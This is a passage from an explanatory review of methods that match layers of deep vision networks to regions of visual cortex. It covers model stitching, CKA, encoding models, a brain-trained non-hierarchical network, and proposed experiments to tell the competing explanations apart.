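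Simple features could also reveal the category. Photographs of aircraft often have a plain blue background, for example, and photographs of forest animals rarely do. A linear map could learn to connect such differences in V1 to a late layer's features, with no signal from IT. Sexton and Love found that ordinary classifiers trained directly on the fMRI data did no better than chance, so any such clues weren't easy to use. But those classifiers had few examples of each category and, unlike the network, hadn't been trained on a million other photographs.

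Grujičić and Illari note that the two experiments they compare assign V4 to different parts of a network. Bashivan and colleagues controlled V4 through the layer that usually matches it, while Sexton and Love found that V4 works best in place of a late layer. Grujičić and Illari conclude that the mechanism remains undetermined. Both findings could be right, because the features that make a V4 neuron fire most strongly needn't be the ones that help the rest of a network classify an object.

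### How well do these methods identify a known layer?

Researchers can test these methods on neural networks, where they know which layers should match. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed training the same design twice from different random starting weights, then checking whether each layer's closest match is the same layer in the other copy. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, ran this check on ten copies of ResNet-18, a convolutional network, and ten copies of a small vision transformer, all trained to sort small pictures into ten categories.

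| Method | ResNet-18 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| CKA, a similarity measure | 96% | 35% |
| Linear map fitted to the layer, scored by its error | 93% | 25% |
| Linear map fitted to the layer, scored by the network's accuracy | 66% | 12% |
| Linear map trained for accuracy, scored by accuracy | 35% | 10% |
| Random choice | 12.5% | 8% |

The method in the third row is the closest to Sexton and Love's main method. It found the right layer about two-thirds of the time in ResNet-18 and hardly more often than chance in the vision transformer. The table counts a neighbouring layer as a mistake, so the matches could still follow roughly the right order despite many of these errors. But these tests used noiseless copies of one design, and matching layers to a brain is much harder.

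A more basic problem with training the map for accuracy is that it can fail to match a layer to itself. When Balogh and Jelasity connected a vision transformer to itself in this way, a layer was its own best match only 24% of the time. They found that the map can produce activity quite unlike what the receiving layers normally process and still lead them to the right answer.

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, connected the early layers of a network that had learned only to recognise plain colours to the late layers of one that recognised handwritten digits. They trained the connecting map to assign each colour to a digit, and the combined network was right 100% of the time, although the pictures contained no digits. Even random numbers worked, as long as they formed ten separate clusters. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*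 argues that such failures occur because the standard test ignores which changes to an input leave each network's representation the same.

This problem affects Sexton and Love's result less, because they fitted their main map to the layer's normal output rather than to the correct answers. (Training for accuracy instead gave a similar pattern across layers but worse recognition.) Even so, a successful substitution shows that the network can separate the categories using the brain's activity, but not that the region and the layer compute those categories in the same way.

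Encoding models can lead to similar mistakes. *System identification of neural systems* replaced the brain with a known network and tested regression as well as CKA. Regression identified the right design out of six for most layers. But for several layers of ResNet-18, which processes each picture in a single forward pass, the best match was CORnet-S, a network with recurrent connections. A neuroscientist who trusted that result would wrongly infer that the system has feedback loops. The artificial recordings had no noise, and the right design was always among the candidates, so real brain data should be harder to interpret.

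### An accurate model without a hierarchy

If the visual cortex works through a series of stages, a model without those stages should predict it less well. St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*. Using about 213,000 responses from the Natural Scenes Dataset, they trained networks to predict brain activity directly instead of naming objects.

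One network had a single series of layers and learned to predict V1, V2, V3 and V4 together. The other had four separate branches, one per area, each trained independently. Both could use layers at every depth to predict each voxel, so either network could learn a hierarchy if that improved its predictions.

The single-branch network predicted about 80% of voxels better than AlexNet did. The four-branch network predicted V1 to V3 about as well as the single-branch network, and it predicted 68% of the voxels in V4 better. It had more adjustable weights, but when St-Yves and colleagues made the two networks the same size, neither design had a clear advantage.

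They then looked for three kinds of hierarchy:

- **Integration:** do later areas combine information from larger parts of the picture? They did in both networks, as they do in the brain.
- **Composition:** do later areas need more processing steps? In the single-branch network, the share of explained variance that only the lower half of the layers could supply fell from about 60% in V1 to 30% in V4. In the four-branch network it was about 75% in V1 to V3 and above 90% in V4, so V4 didn't need deeper layers than V1.
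- **Entailment:** does a model of a later area also contain what is needed to model the earlier ones? If so, features learned for V4 should predict V1 well, but features learned for V1 should predict V4 badly. On an index where 1 means a strict hierarchy and 0 means none, AlexNet scored 1.0, the single-branch network 0.9 and the four-branch network 0.3.

An accurate model of these areas therefore doesn't need the second or third kind of hierarchy. St-Yves and colleagues suggest that deeper layers of a single-branch network best predict later areas simply because both respond to more of the picture. That can't fully explain the pattern in DINOv3, because its first block can already draw on the entire picture.

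The result doesn't show that the brain lacks a hierarchy. Inactivating V1 in animals greatly reduces activity in V2, V3 and V4, whereas removing the V1 branch of the four-branch network would have no effect on the other three branches. The network is therefore plainly wrong as a wiring diagram. Yet its predictions were strongly correlated with those of the single-branch network, even in V4, so it is hard to tell the two networks apart by prediction alone.

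A better model could also change the result. Depending on the person and area, the brain-trained networks explained between 37% and 78% of the variance that any model could explain, and explaining the rest might require a hierarchy. All four branches began with the first two layers of an AlexNet trained to name objects, so they weren't entirely independent. fMRI mixes the first wave of signals with later feedback, which could hide a hierarchy that exists only briefly.

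### When information persists across layers

The order could also arise if each region responds to information that many layers share. An early layer may contain edges, textures and a rough layout, and later layers may gradually lose the edges while keeping the rest. A region that responds to layout would then match a wide range of layers, and small differences in scale, noise or format would determine which layer matched best. Across regions, the best layers could still follow a rough order, because the network loses edges before it loses layout.

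Such a region should have a flat layer profile, as the ventral hub did with vision models in Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla's study. They think the lateral hub's match with language models, which was present from the first layer, may depend more on roughly which things a caption mentions than on how the sentence combines them. Information about which things are mentioned is available at every layer. The profiles in Yang and colleagues' three-language study were also flat, though low scores may explain much of the flatness.

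The flat profiles are better evidence that information persists than the results of *Model Stitching (2023)*. That study found that the output of a late layer could often replace that of a much earlier one, although each layer should have discarded some of the detail that earlier layers use. But Balogh and Jelasity's results show that a map trained for accuracy can connect the two layers successfully without restoring that detail.

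Persistence can't explain every result. Vision models usually predict V1 clearly less well as depth increases, so the late layers must lose something that V1 represents, or at least hold it in a form that a weighted sum can't use. Persistence is a more plausible explanation for regions in the middle of the visual pathway and for much of the language data.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

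Ordinary photographs are a weak test because different layers make similar predictions for them. Suppose a voxel responds exactly to what layer A contains, plus unrelated noise. If layer B's prediction has a correlation of ρ with layer A's, then

score of B = ρ × score of A.

When ρ is 0.95, if layer A scores 0.30, layer B scores 0.285, and noise can easily hide that difference. If researchers chose or generated pictures that lowered ρ to 0.5, layer B would score 0.15. They could also repeat Bashivan and colleagues' experiment with several layers, generating images from each to drive the same V4 site. If only one layer's images drove the site, that would be much stronger evidence for a specific match than a small lead in an encoding score.

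Researchers could also change the network by training two versions that recognise objects equally well, but making one discard fine detail several layers sooner. If the layer that best predicts V1 also came earlier in that version, the match would depend on the fine detail rather than on the number of steps the network had taken. If it stayed at the same depth, the number of steps might matter.

To test the feedback account, researchers could silence IT in an animal while recording from V1 and V4, then repeat the substitution test. If feedback supplies the information about objects, silencing IT should make V1 and V4 worse at driving a late layer. A cheaper test, without animals, would be to simulate V1 with simple edge filters, add as much blur and noise as fMRI has, and run the same analysis on the simulated data. If the simulated V1 also did best in late layers, feedback wouldn't be needed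 to explain Sexton and Love's fMRI result.

St-Yves and colleagues propose repeating their tests with recordings faster than fMRI. An accurate model of the brain's first response to a picture, before much feedback can arrive, might need a hierarchy even if a model of the slower fMRI response doesn't.
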